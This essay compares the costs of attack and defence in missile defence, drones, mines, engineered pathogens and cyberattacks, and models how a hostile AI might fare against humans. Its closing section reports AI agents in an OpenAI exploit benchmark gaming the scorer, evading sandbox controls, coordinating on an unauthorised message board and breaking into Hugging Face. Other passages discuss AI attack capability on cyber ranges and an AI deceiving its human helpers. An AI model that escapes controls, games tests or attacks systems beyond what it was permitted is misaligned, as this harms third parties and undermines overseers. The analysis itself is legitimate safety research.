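Militaries buy both weapons and defences against them, so both have real prices. Analysts often use a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of one more unit of attack with the cost of the defence that cancels it. If it takes a $2 million missile to stop a $20,000 drone, the ratio is 100 to 1 against the defender.

The figures for drones and mines come from actual fighting, but those for nuclear missile defence are estimates, because nobody has had to shoot down a nuclear missile in a war.

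### Nitze's test

In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan's government funded research on shooting down Soviet missiles, known as the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed three criteria for judging the results. A defence had to be effective, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" (Costlow, 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). According to a press clipping from the period, held by the Reagan Library (2025), the last criterion meant that overwhelming the defence would cost the Soviets more than maintaining it would cost the United States.

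"At the margin" means that the test compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of stopping it, and ignores what the defence cost to set up. Suppose a shield costs $100 billion to build, and each missile costs the Soviets $20 million. If stopping one more missile costs $1 million, the shield passes. If it costs $40 million, the Soviets can defeat the shield by building more missiles, and will spend less than the Americans.

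American officials knew this was a possible response. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a speech Nitze gave in February 1985 includes a private note by Kenneth Dam, the Deputy Secretary of State. Dam wrote that the Soviets were arguing they would have to build up their intercontinental missiles if the American programme went ahead.

Costlow points out that cost is only one way to judge a defence. A force planner may care more about the chance of hitting a missile, and a president about reliability.

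The result of Nitze's test can also depend on a single technical assumption. Brilliant Pebbles was a plan for thousands of small satellites that would ram missiles soon after launch. In 1990, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that it would be cost-effective at the margin, assuming that the satellites would have about 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate that the missile's engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. The 600 seconds included the time the missile took to release its ten warheads, so a satellite that arrived near the end would be too late to stop most of them.

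The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller that a missile only 5% heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. This change would cost the attacker little, but the defender would need many more satellites to have one in range before the burn ended.

### Interceptors in orbit

A satellite low enough to reach a rising missile can't stay above one place, so at any moment nearly all the satellites are too far away to help. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take 5,500 orbiting interceptors, if commanders had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Deploying them would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile stopped.

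The society estimates, from American prices, that one more missile costs about $20 million, and says the defender would have to spend 1,000 times as much to match it. The 1,000 is rough, since the society's own figures give a ratio of 500 to 900. The society says the ratio would still be very bad for the defender if the cost estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

Golden Dome is Donald Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the space layer would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once. If each missile required two shots, 20 of the 7,800 interceptors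 would have to be in range. Each interceptor satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 of them over the 20 years.

| Estimate | What the money buys | Cost | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | First deployment against 10 North Korean missiles | $100–180 billion | $10–18 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | Space layer against 10 missiles, with replacements for 20 years | $743 billion | $74 billion |
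| Stein and colleagues | First deployment against 34 heavy Russian missiles, with two interceptors for each | $4 billion | $0.12 billion |

The last estimate is so much lower partly because Stein and colleagues assume a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low. They also count an interception as a success if it happens before the missile releases its final warhead. This gives the interceptors an extra 100 seconds after the missile's engines stop, but most of the warheads would get through. A ratio can therefore look good because the analyst has set a low standard for success.

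Cheaper launches may not lower the cost of space interceptors much. The American Physical Society thought that falling launch prices could cut it by a factor of ten or more. But the Congressional Budget Office already assumes a very low launch price of $500 per kilogram, and launches still make up less than 5% of its cost estimate for the space layer. Most of the money would go on the satellites.

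An enemy could also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study that estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended Brilliant Pebbles. They add that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

People also disputed the cost of countermeasures in the 1980s, with both sides estimating the price of equipment that nobody had built. One Soviet source claimed that an effective set would cost only 1% or 2% as much as the American system. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that most countermeasures would cost more, and probably work less well, than critics alleged. It concluded that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose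 the programme.

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years, far less than the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. In September 2026 he said the first stage would defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. This is much less than Trump's order called for, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the estimates comes from the narrower aim.

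Guetlein has also said that he won't put space interceptors into production unless they are affordable. That is an easier test than Nitze's, because the United States might be able to afford a defence that an enemy could overwhelm for much less money.

Defense One (2026) reports that the budget office's system would cost $448 billion without the space layer. Interceptors launched from the ground or from ships have much better price ratios than space-based ones. One American model, the SM-3 Block IIA, costs about $30 million, so firing two at a $20 million missile gives a ratio of only 3 to 1. That ratio assumes that the interceptors work, but the American Physical Society found that the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defence without producing a system shown to be effective against realistic intercontinental threats.

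### Drones and cruise missiles

From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea shot down drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, often with missiles that cost about $2 million each. The drones cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, so the missile often cost around 100 times as much as the drone, or more.

Ukraine has had a similar problem with Russia's Shahed drones, which common estimates put at $20,000 to $50,000 each. An interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome*, so the ratio is between 80 and 200 to 1. These ratios compare one missile with one drone and leave out the radar, the crew and any second missile the defender fires to be safe.

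Lieutenant General Gainey of the US Army told Congress that firing expensive missiles at cheap drones was "an unsustainable economic exchange". Guetlein said much the same in April 2026 about using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against cheaper threats.

Defenders have since found cheaper methods. By 2025, Ukraine was using small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and hits its target one time in three, the defender spends $9,000 on average to stop an attack drone that may have cost $40,000, a ratio of more than 4 to 1 in the defender's favour. These interceptors are too slow to catch ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs Patriots for those.

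Lasers could make each shot cheaper still, but they cost a lot to buy. The American Physical Society cites an estimate of about $100 million each for 60-kilowatt lasers bought in small numbers, roughly the price of 25 Patriot interceptors. The US Army tried less powerful lasers in the Middle East in 2024 and had severe difficulties. A laser has to stay focused on a drone for some seconds to disable it, and dust and moisture in the air weaken the beam.

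Cruise missiles are a separate problem because they fly close to the ground. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* notes that the systems the United States uses against long-range ballistic missiles are ill-suited to stopping cruise missiles. A country that wants protection from both has to pay for two kinds of defence, while an attacker can choose whichever missile gets through more cheaply.

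### Land mines

United Nations officials often said in the 1990s that a land mine cost $3 to $30 to buy and $300 to $1,000 to remove. These figures imply that removing a mine cost from 10 to more than 300 times as much as buying one.

The cost per mine depends heavily on how many mines there are, because most of the work is searching ground that turns out to be empty. Suppose a field costs $10,000 to search. Each mine then costs $100 to remove if the field contains 100 mines and $5,000 if it contains two, although the work is nearly the same. The cost per square metre is therefore usually more informative.

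With mines, cheap destruction can also help the defender. An army that mines its own territory forces an invader to clear a path. The invader may need only a narrow lane, but farmers who return after the war need the whole field to be safe. Anyone who wants to use the land has to pay to clear it, while someone who only wants to deny it to others can leave the mines in place. Humans would have the same disadvantage against an AI that could damage an environment it did not need.

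### Why a bad ratio can still be affordable

Suppose an attacker sends a $40,000 drone at an electrical substation, where a hit would do $20 million of damage. The drone has an 80% chance of hitting if nobody stops it. A $4 million interceptor would work 90% of the time, so firing it would prevent $14.4 million of damage on average. The defender should fire, even though the interceptor costs 100 times as much as the drone. If the drone were heading for a $1 million warehouse, the interceptor would prevent only $720,000 of damage on average, and the defender should let the drone through.

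Whether the defender can keep doing this depends on both sides' budgets. Stopping 1,000 drones a year this way costs $4 billion, or 1% of a $400 billion budget. The drones cost the attacker $40 million, or two thirds of a $60 million budget. The attacker is therefore much closer to running out of money, despite the favourable cost ratio.

If defence cost 100 times as much as attack, humans with 99% of the world's resources would fall just short of being able to defend against an unaligned AI with the other 1%, assuming both spent everything on this contest. Interceptor drones that cost less than their targets would give humans an enormous advantage.

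A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. The Cipher Brief puts the cost of a Patriot battery at $1.1 billion, including $690 million for about 170 interceptors. An attacker could exhaust them with 170 drones costing about $7 million in total, and the defender might then be helpless until more interceptors arrived. The battery can also engage only five targets at once, so a large group of drones arriving together could overwhelm it sooner.

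The same reasoning applies to nuclear missiles, with much larger numbers. The American Physical Society says a single warhead could kill a million people in a major American city. If we value each life at $10 million, that is a loss of $10 trillion. The budget office's $1.2 trillion system would be worth buying if it had more than a 12% chance of preventing one such strike over its 20 years.

But an enemy could add another ten missiles for about $200 million. If costs rose in proportion, doubling the space layer to match would cost another $743 billion. Nitze's test is useful here because it shows whether the enemy can cheaply undo the defence. The value of a city shows only how much we should be willing to pay for a defence the enemy can't undo.

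### Has the overall balance ever changed?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that new technology has rarely changed the overall balance between attack and defence. His main evidence is the yearly rate of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

Tabarrok makes a similar argument about computers and biology. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have not taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks. He therefore thinks that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between attack and defence needs strong evidence.

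He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also need to defend themselves. Invaders have to hold the territory they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers from intruders. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore barely change the balance of power.

Critics replied that deaths in war are a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. The First World War had one of the highest death rates on the graph, even though defenders famously had the advantage.

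Another reply is that a shift in the balance between attack and defence may show up in what people stop building. Suppose raiders burn 1% of the warehouses along a coast each year. If faster ships let them burn 10%, merchants may move inland, and recorded losses may fall even though the raiders have become far more dangerous. Similarly, one commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that modern encryption gave defenders a huge advantage, which made online commerce possible. Without encryption, the internet might be much smaller but lose the same proportion of its value to criminals, so Tabarrok's measure would miss the difference.

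This reply seems to me a valid objection to his measure, but it does not show that the balance has shifted in any particular case. To find out, we would need to add up what people spend on protection and the value of what they give up for safety, such as farmland left empty because it might contain mines. Tabarrok reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020. He attributes the increase to economic growth and the growing share of the economy that is online.

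### Attackers that want to survive

The price ratios and Tabarrok's long-run data are compatible. A weapon can have a 100-to-1 cost advantage for a few years until defenders find a cheaper answer, as Ukraine did about three years after Russia began using Shahed drones. Some answers take much longer. The United States began studying space interceptors in 1961 and still has none in service. Defenders had time to look for answers because they survived the attacks in the meantime. AI might speed up the search for answers, the attack, or both.

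In all these cases, the government or movement behind the attack wanted to survive. American intelligence agencies think that North Korea built its nuclear missiles mainly to stop other countries from overthrowing its rulers. The United States can therefore rely partly on the threat of retaliation, even though its missile defences are weak. That threat would have much less effect on an AI that did not mind being destroyed, so defenders would have to rely more on physical defences. Such an AI would also have less reason to spend anything on defending itself, which would weaken Tabarrok's explanation.

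An attacker like this could also put everything it owns into one attack. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources does so, while humans spend 5% of their 99% on defence. Humans would then outspend the AI by only about 5 to 1, so a cost ratio much lower than those for drones or missiles would be enough to defeat them. Humans could spend far more in an emergency, but only if they saw the attack coming.

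## Engineered pathogens: cost estimates and trials

Engineered pathogens are the usual example of cheap destruction because a contagious disease makes its own copies. An army has to buy a thousand missiles to hit a thousand targets, but an attacker using a pathogen pays only once, and other people bear the cost of containing it. No known attack has caused a pandemic, so the best evidence of the damage one could do comes from Covid-19. Evidence of how hard an attack would be to carry out comes from laboratory trials and tests of AI models.

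### What a pandemic costs

The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost to the United States alone at $16 trillion. About half of this was lost output, and the rest was the monetary value they assigned to deaths and damaged health. Their forecast, made before any vaccine was available, assumed that the pandemic would be largely over within a year. The International Monetary Fund later expected the world to lose nearly $14 trillion of output by the end of 2024, not counting the value of lives lost.

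Preparing for a pandemic costs far less. In 2022, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on it. A 2021 American government plan came to about $65 billion over seven to ten years, with more than a third for vaccines. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from companies. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

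At $31 billion a year, preparedness pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%. Nobody can check this judgement against past cases. If it is right, and such a pandemic did only the $16 trillion of damage that Cutler and Summers forecast for one country, the expected loss would be $160 billion to $320 billion a year.

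The attack could be much cheaper still. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), which summarises a RAND report on attack and defence in biology, says making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions. If the attack costs $500,000, a year of preparedness costs 62,000 times as much. This ratio overstates the defender's disadvantage, because preparedness spending also protects against natural diseases and other attacks, and the attack estimate leaves out failed attempts and the expertise needed.

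Even so, the ratio is far worse than the 99 to 1 that a majority with 99% of the world's resources could match. This matters less because $31 billion is only about 0.03% of what the world produces in a year, and humans could afford to spend many times more. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could also afford the attack many times over, so money would not limit either side. The outcome would depend on whether the defence arrived in time and whether the attacker was able to carry out the attack.

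### Developing a defence and delivering it

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days and gave a volunteer the first dose in March, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until 326 days after the sequence was published. Testing took most of that time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the 326 days to 100, and asked for $3.5 billion over five years for this and its other work.

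Delivery is a separate and larger expense. Lalani and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* in 2023 that, from the start of the pandemic to March 2022, the American government spent $2.2 billion on clinical trials of mRNA vaccines and $29.2 billion on buying doses. The price of a dose also covered some of the companies' research, so the split isn't exact. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The American plan of 2021 was to have enough vaccine for the whole country within 130 days of recognising a threat, and for the world within 200. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine within hours would shorten these times only slightly, unless it also sped up testing and manufacturing.

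A vaccine that takes 100 days to produce is of little use against a fast-spreading disease unless other measures slow the spread first. Suppose infections double every five days and doctors notice the disease when 1,000 people have it. After 100 days, infections would have doubled 20 times, in theory reaching a billion. If other measures lengthen the doubling time to 25 days, infections double only four times, and 16,000 people are infected when the vaccine is ready.

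Protective equipment can do this from the first day if it is already stockpiled. In March 2020, American officials said that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion respirator masks, and that the country had about 1% of that. Reusable masks would make a stockpile cheaper. If each costs $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement filters.

Earlier detection also helps, because it starts the response when fewer people are infected. In the example above, noticing the disease 15 days sooner would cut the number infected at detection by seven eighths. Moulange favours testing sewage for the genetic material of many kinds of organism at once. Such a system could find an engineered disease for which no test exists, though it would save lives only if governments acted on the warning.

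### A trial with novices

Even with cheap materials, an attack is hard if few people have the skills. Until recently, many experts thought the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by working in a laboratory. AI models then began to do very well on written tests of this knowledge. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

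In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model could help a beginner do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together simulated work with viruses, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

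The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial was also too small to rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few participants succeeded that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

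The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore make success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Other results suggested that AI helped. On one basic task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's paper on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

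That is a fair reading for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it does not tell us much about the models of 2026, partly because the participants' failures were not only a matter of poor manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined their conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models can correct that, and the analysis found that accuracy rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Whether beginners would then succeed in a laboratory is still a guess, since they may not follow more accurate advice properly.

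AI models already help beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer, which require no manual laboratory skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI models did better than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

The trial could also have made the work look easier than it is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one process. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

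Beginners may be the wrong people to study. Moulange thinks AI is most helpful to people with intermediate skills, who know enough to use good advice but can't yet do everything themselves. He says Anthropic's tests found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people with doctorates little benefit, but that Claude Opus 4.5 helped them enough to come close to the company's threshold for concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

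### Thresholds in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

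Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less sure about ruling out CB-2. The *Claude Fable 5* card from June calls this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, released in September, "with some uncertainty".

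Outsiders can check only part of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dates from May 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, in October 2026 and rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI's other rating, "Critical", indicates greater danger. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, but refuses fewer questions.

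Refusals can make a model score below its ability. On a test of knowledge about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of questions and answered 63.3% correctly. Rosalind, which has the same underlying model, refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind scored 85% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI says its tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm.

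These thresholds mostly concern what a model could help people do. Developers have only begun to test how well a rogue AI could run a laboratory itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out weeks of harmless laboratory work, including recovering from mistakes, without guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. In another test, two experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards and found it weak at devising new kinds of biological threat. They deliberately used simple, open-ended prompts, so a skilled attacker might get more out of it.

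### Does biology favour attack?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries more about biology than any other area of misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that biology favours attack over defence, mainly because of speed. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely fast, much of the damage happens before the response begins.

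He also worries that AI will give people who want to cause a plague the ability to do it. The people most able to do so now tend to have long training, good careers and a lot to lose, but an AI that could guide anyone through the work would give the same ability to people with less to lose. He thinks AI may already have doubled or tripled the chance of success in some relevant areas by mid-2025. The Hong trial's interval for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic's measurements may not have covered the same kind of work.

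Amodei concludes that prevention will have to be the main defence for now. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous answers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he fears that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The United States has since introduced new rules on such orders, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that experts have cautiously praised them.

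Amodei concedes that better technology could shift the balance towards defence, and the opposing case starts from this point. An air filter or a good mask works in roughly the same way whatever disease the attacker chooses. It also works from the first hour, because nobody has to develop it after the attack.

Such defences also do well on Nitze's test, because an attacker can't cheaply overwhelm them. Cleaning the air costs the defender no more against ten new pathogens than against one, whereas each new pathogen may require a new vaccine and another worldwide campaign.

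A made-up example shows how much such measures might achieve. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and four fifths of infections happen in buildings where air cleaning would prevent 70% of them. Suppose also that masks would prevent 40% of the remaining infections.

| Measures in place | People infected by each case | New infections in the tenth round, from one case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,049 |
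| Masks only | 1.8 | 357 |
| Air cleaning only | 1.32 | 16 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.1 |

The disease dies out with both measures, while with air cleaning alone it still spreads, but slowly enough to leave time for a vaccine. If this cost $100 per person, covering the United States would cost about $33 billion a year, roughly what the World Bank and the World Health Organization wanted the whole world to spend annually on preparedness.

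The defence depends more on the pathogen than it appears to. If each case infected six people instead of three, both measures together would still leave 1.58 new infections per case, and the tenth round of infection would have about 100 cases. Air filters also do little against diseases that spread by touch or through food, and people have to keep wearing the masks. Moulange would add vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, several of which are in the later stages of clinical trials. He suggests giving them in advance to soldiers and essential workers, so that a country could keep functioning during an attack.

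I think Amodei is right about the present, since most buildings lack such protection and most countries lack an adequate stockpile. His argument about speed is weaker against defences that people install beforehand. The main doubt is whether anyone will pay for these defences and maintain them for decades without an attack to justify the expense.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that any advance in biology raises the risk of extinction, even if it helps defenders more than attackers, because nobody today knows how to make a disease that would kill everyone and the risk is therefore roughly zero. One commenter replied that in software, defenders who get a powerful model first can fix flaws before attackers find them. This would work in biology only if defenders used their head start to build physical defences, which takes much longer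 than the overnight patch a company can make to its software. Replacing the ventilation in every school, for example, would take years.

### When the attacker is an AI

Amodei thinks many violent people may find disease an unattractive weapon, because it could infect them too and is hard to aim. A government that wanted to spare its own population would need a vaccine or treatment ready first, and its enemies might notice the preparations or copy the vaccine. These risks wouldn't deter an AI, which can't be infected and may have nobody it wants to spare.

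Suppose an attacker gains 10 if an attack succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and the chance of success is 50%. An AI would gain 4.5 on average by attacking. A human with the same odds, but also a 30% chance of losing a family and country they value at 50, would lose 10.5 on average. To discourage the AI by defence alone, humans would have to cut its chance of success to about 9%. If they could also find the AI and shut it down after a failed attack, raising its loss to 10, cutting the chance below 50% would be enough.

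Tracing an attack to its source could therefore matter as much against an AI as against a government. Moulange wants better methods for identifying engineered pathogens and who made them, because the fear of punishment might deter attackers. That fear would have less effect on an AI with copies in places humans couldn't reach.

An AI attacker would still need a laboratory, equipment and probably people to do the physical work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps researchers less with lab work than with other parts of their work. Moulange objects to stories in which a superintelligence simply makes a weapon and everyone dies, because each thing the AI needs gives humans a chance to stop it. But an AI might deceive the people helping it about the purpose of their work. Many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed they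 were working on vaccines. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

A contagious disease is also an awkward threat for an AI that wants concessions. The blackmailer in Schwarz and Sonin's model wins concessions by repeatedly running small risks, but nobody can call off an outbreak once the victim has agreed to give in. The AI would do better to threaten a release without carrying it out, but it would then have to convince humans that it had the weapon. Any convincing evidence might help them find the laboratory or start work on a vaccine.

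## Attacks on software and infrastructure: incident reports and tests of AI agents

An AI that attacks people through their computers does not need a laboratory or anyone to do physical work for it. Many researchers think such attacks are also cheap. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which reviews the literature, finds that scholars lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage in cyberspace but have not reached a consensus.

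### What Stuxnet cost

The technology scholar Rebecca Slayton challenged this view in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) by estimating what both sides spent on Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggested that the worm could be the reason.

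Skilled labour was the main cost for both sides. Slayton explains in a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), that the attack required hackers who could find unknown flaws and nuclear engineers who knew how to disrupt enrichment. The greatest expense was intelligence. The attackers needed human spies because people generally don't keep computer records of the detailed methods for running centrifuges. The defenders mostly needed people to manage and protect their systems.

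Slayton concluded that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months, and that it probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence only tens of millions. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she calls these order-of-magnitude estimates. Taken literally, they mean the attack could have cost anywhere from about 2 to about 45 times as much as the defence.

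The attack may still have been worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year. If a three-month delay was worth a quarter of that, a $300 million attack would have been worth about eight times what it cost. She warns against complacency about infrastructure because a determined attacker may accept the high cost.

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objects to Slayton's analysis on the grounds that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Natanz had no outside network connections, so it was cheap to protect and expensive to attack. Slayton replied that the case is worth studying because many states want to cause physical damage through computers. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that the cost ratio applies to other attacks. Slayton herself says the balance depends on the particular adversaries,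 their skills and their goals.

AI could greatly reduce some of these costs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and warns that AI could replace much of the skilled labour involved. The spies who learned how a particular plant worked would be harder to replace. Stuxnet's designers also wanted the sabotage to be precise and hidden. An AI trying only to cause damage, whether or not it was discovered, would have a simpler goal, which makes an attack cheaper according to Slayton's theory.

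### AI agents against simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

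With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial systems, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had done so before. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so AISI learned little from its failure about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

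AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time, counting from late 2024, to 4.7 months, which means growing about sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

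The trend before those two models doesn't depend much on any single result, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The newest results are harder to interpret because the tasks are too easy to show Mythos Preview's limit. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and it solved all six every time.

The ranges are also easier than real targets. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

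Defenders can limit an attacker's chance of success by learning from a failed attempt. If an attack works 60% of the time, five independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 60%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym and fewer safeguards than in its public products. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

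*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research non-profit METR with help from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers to submit, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which it did not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

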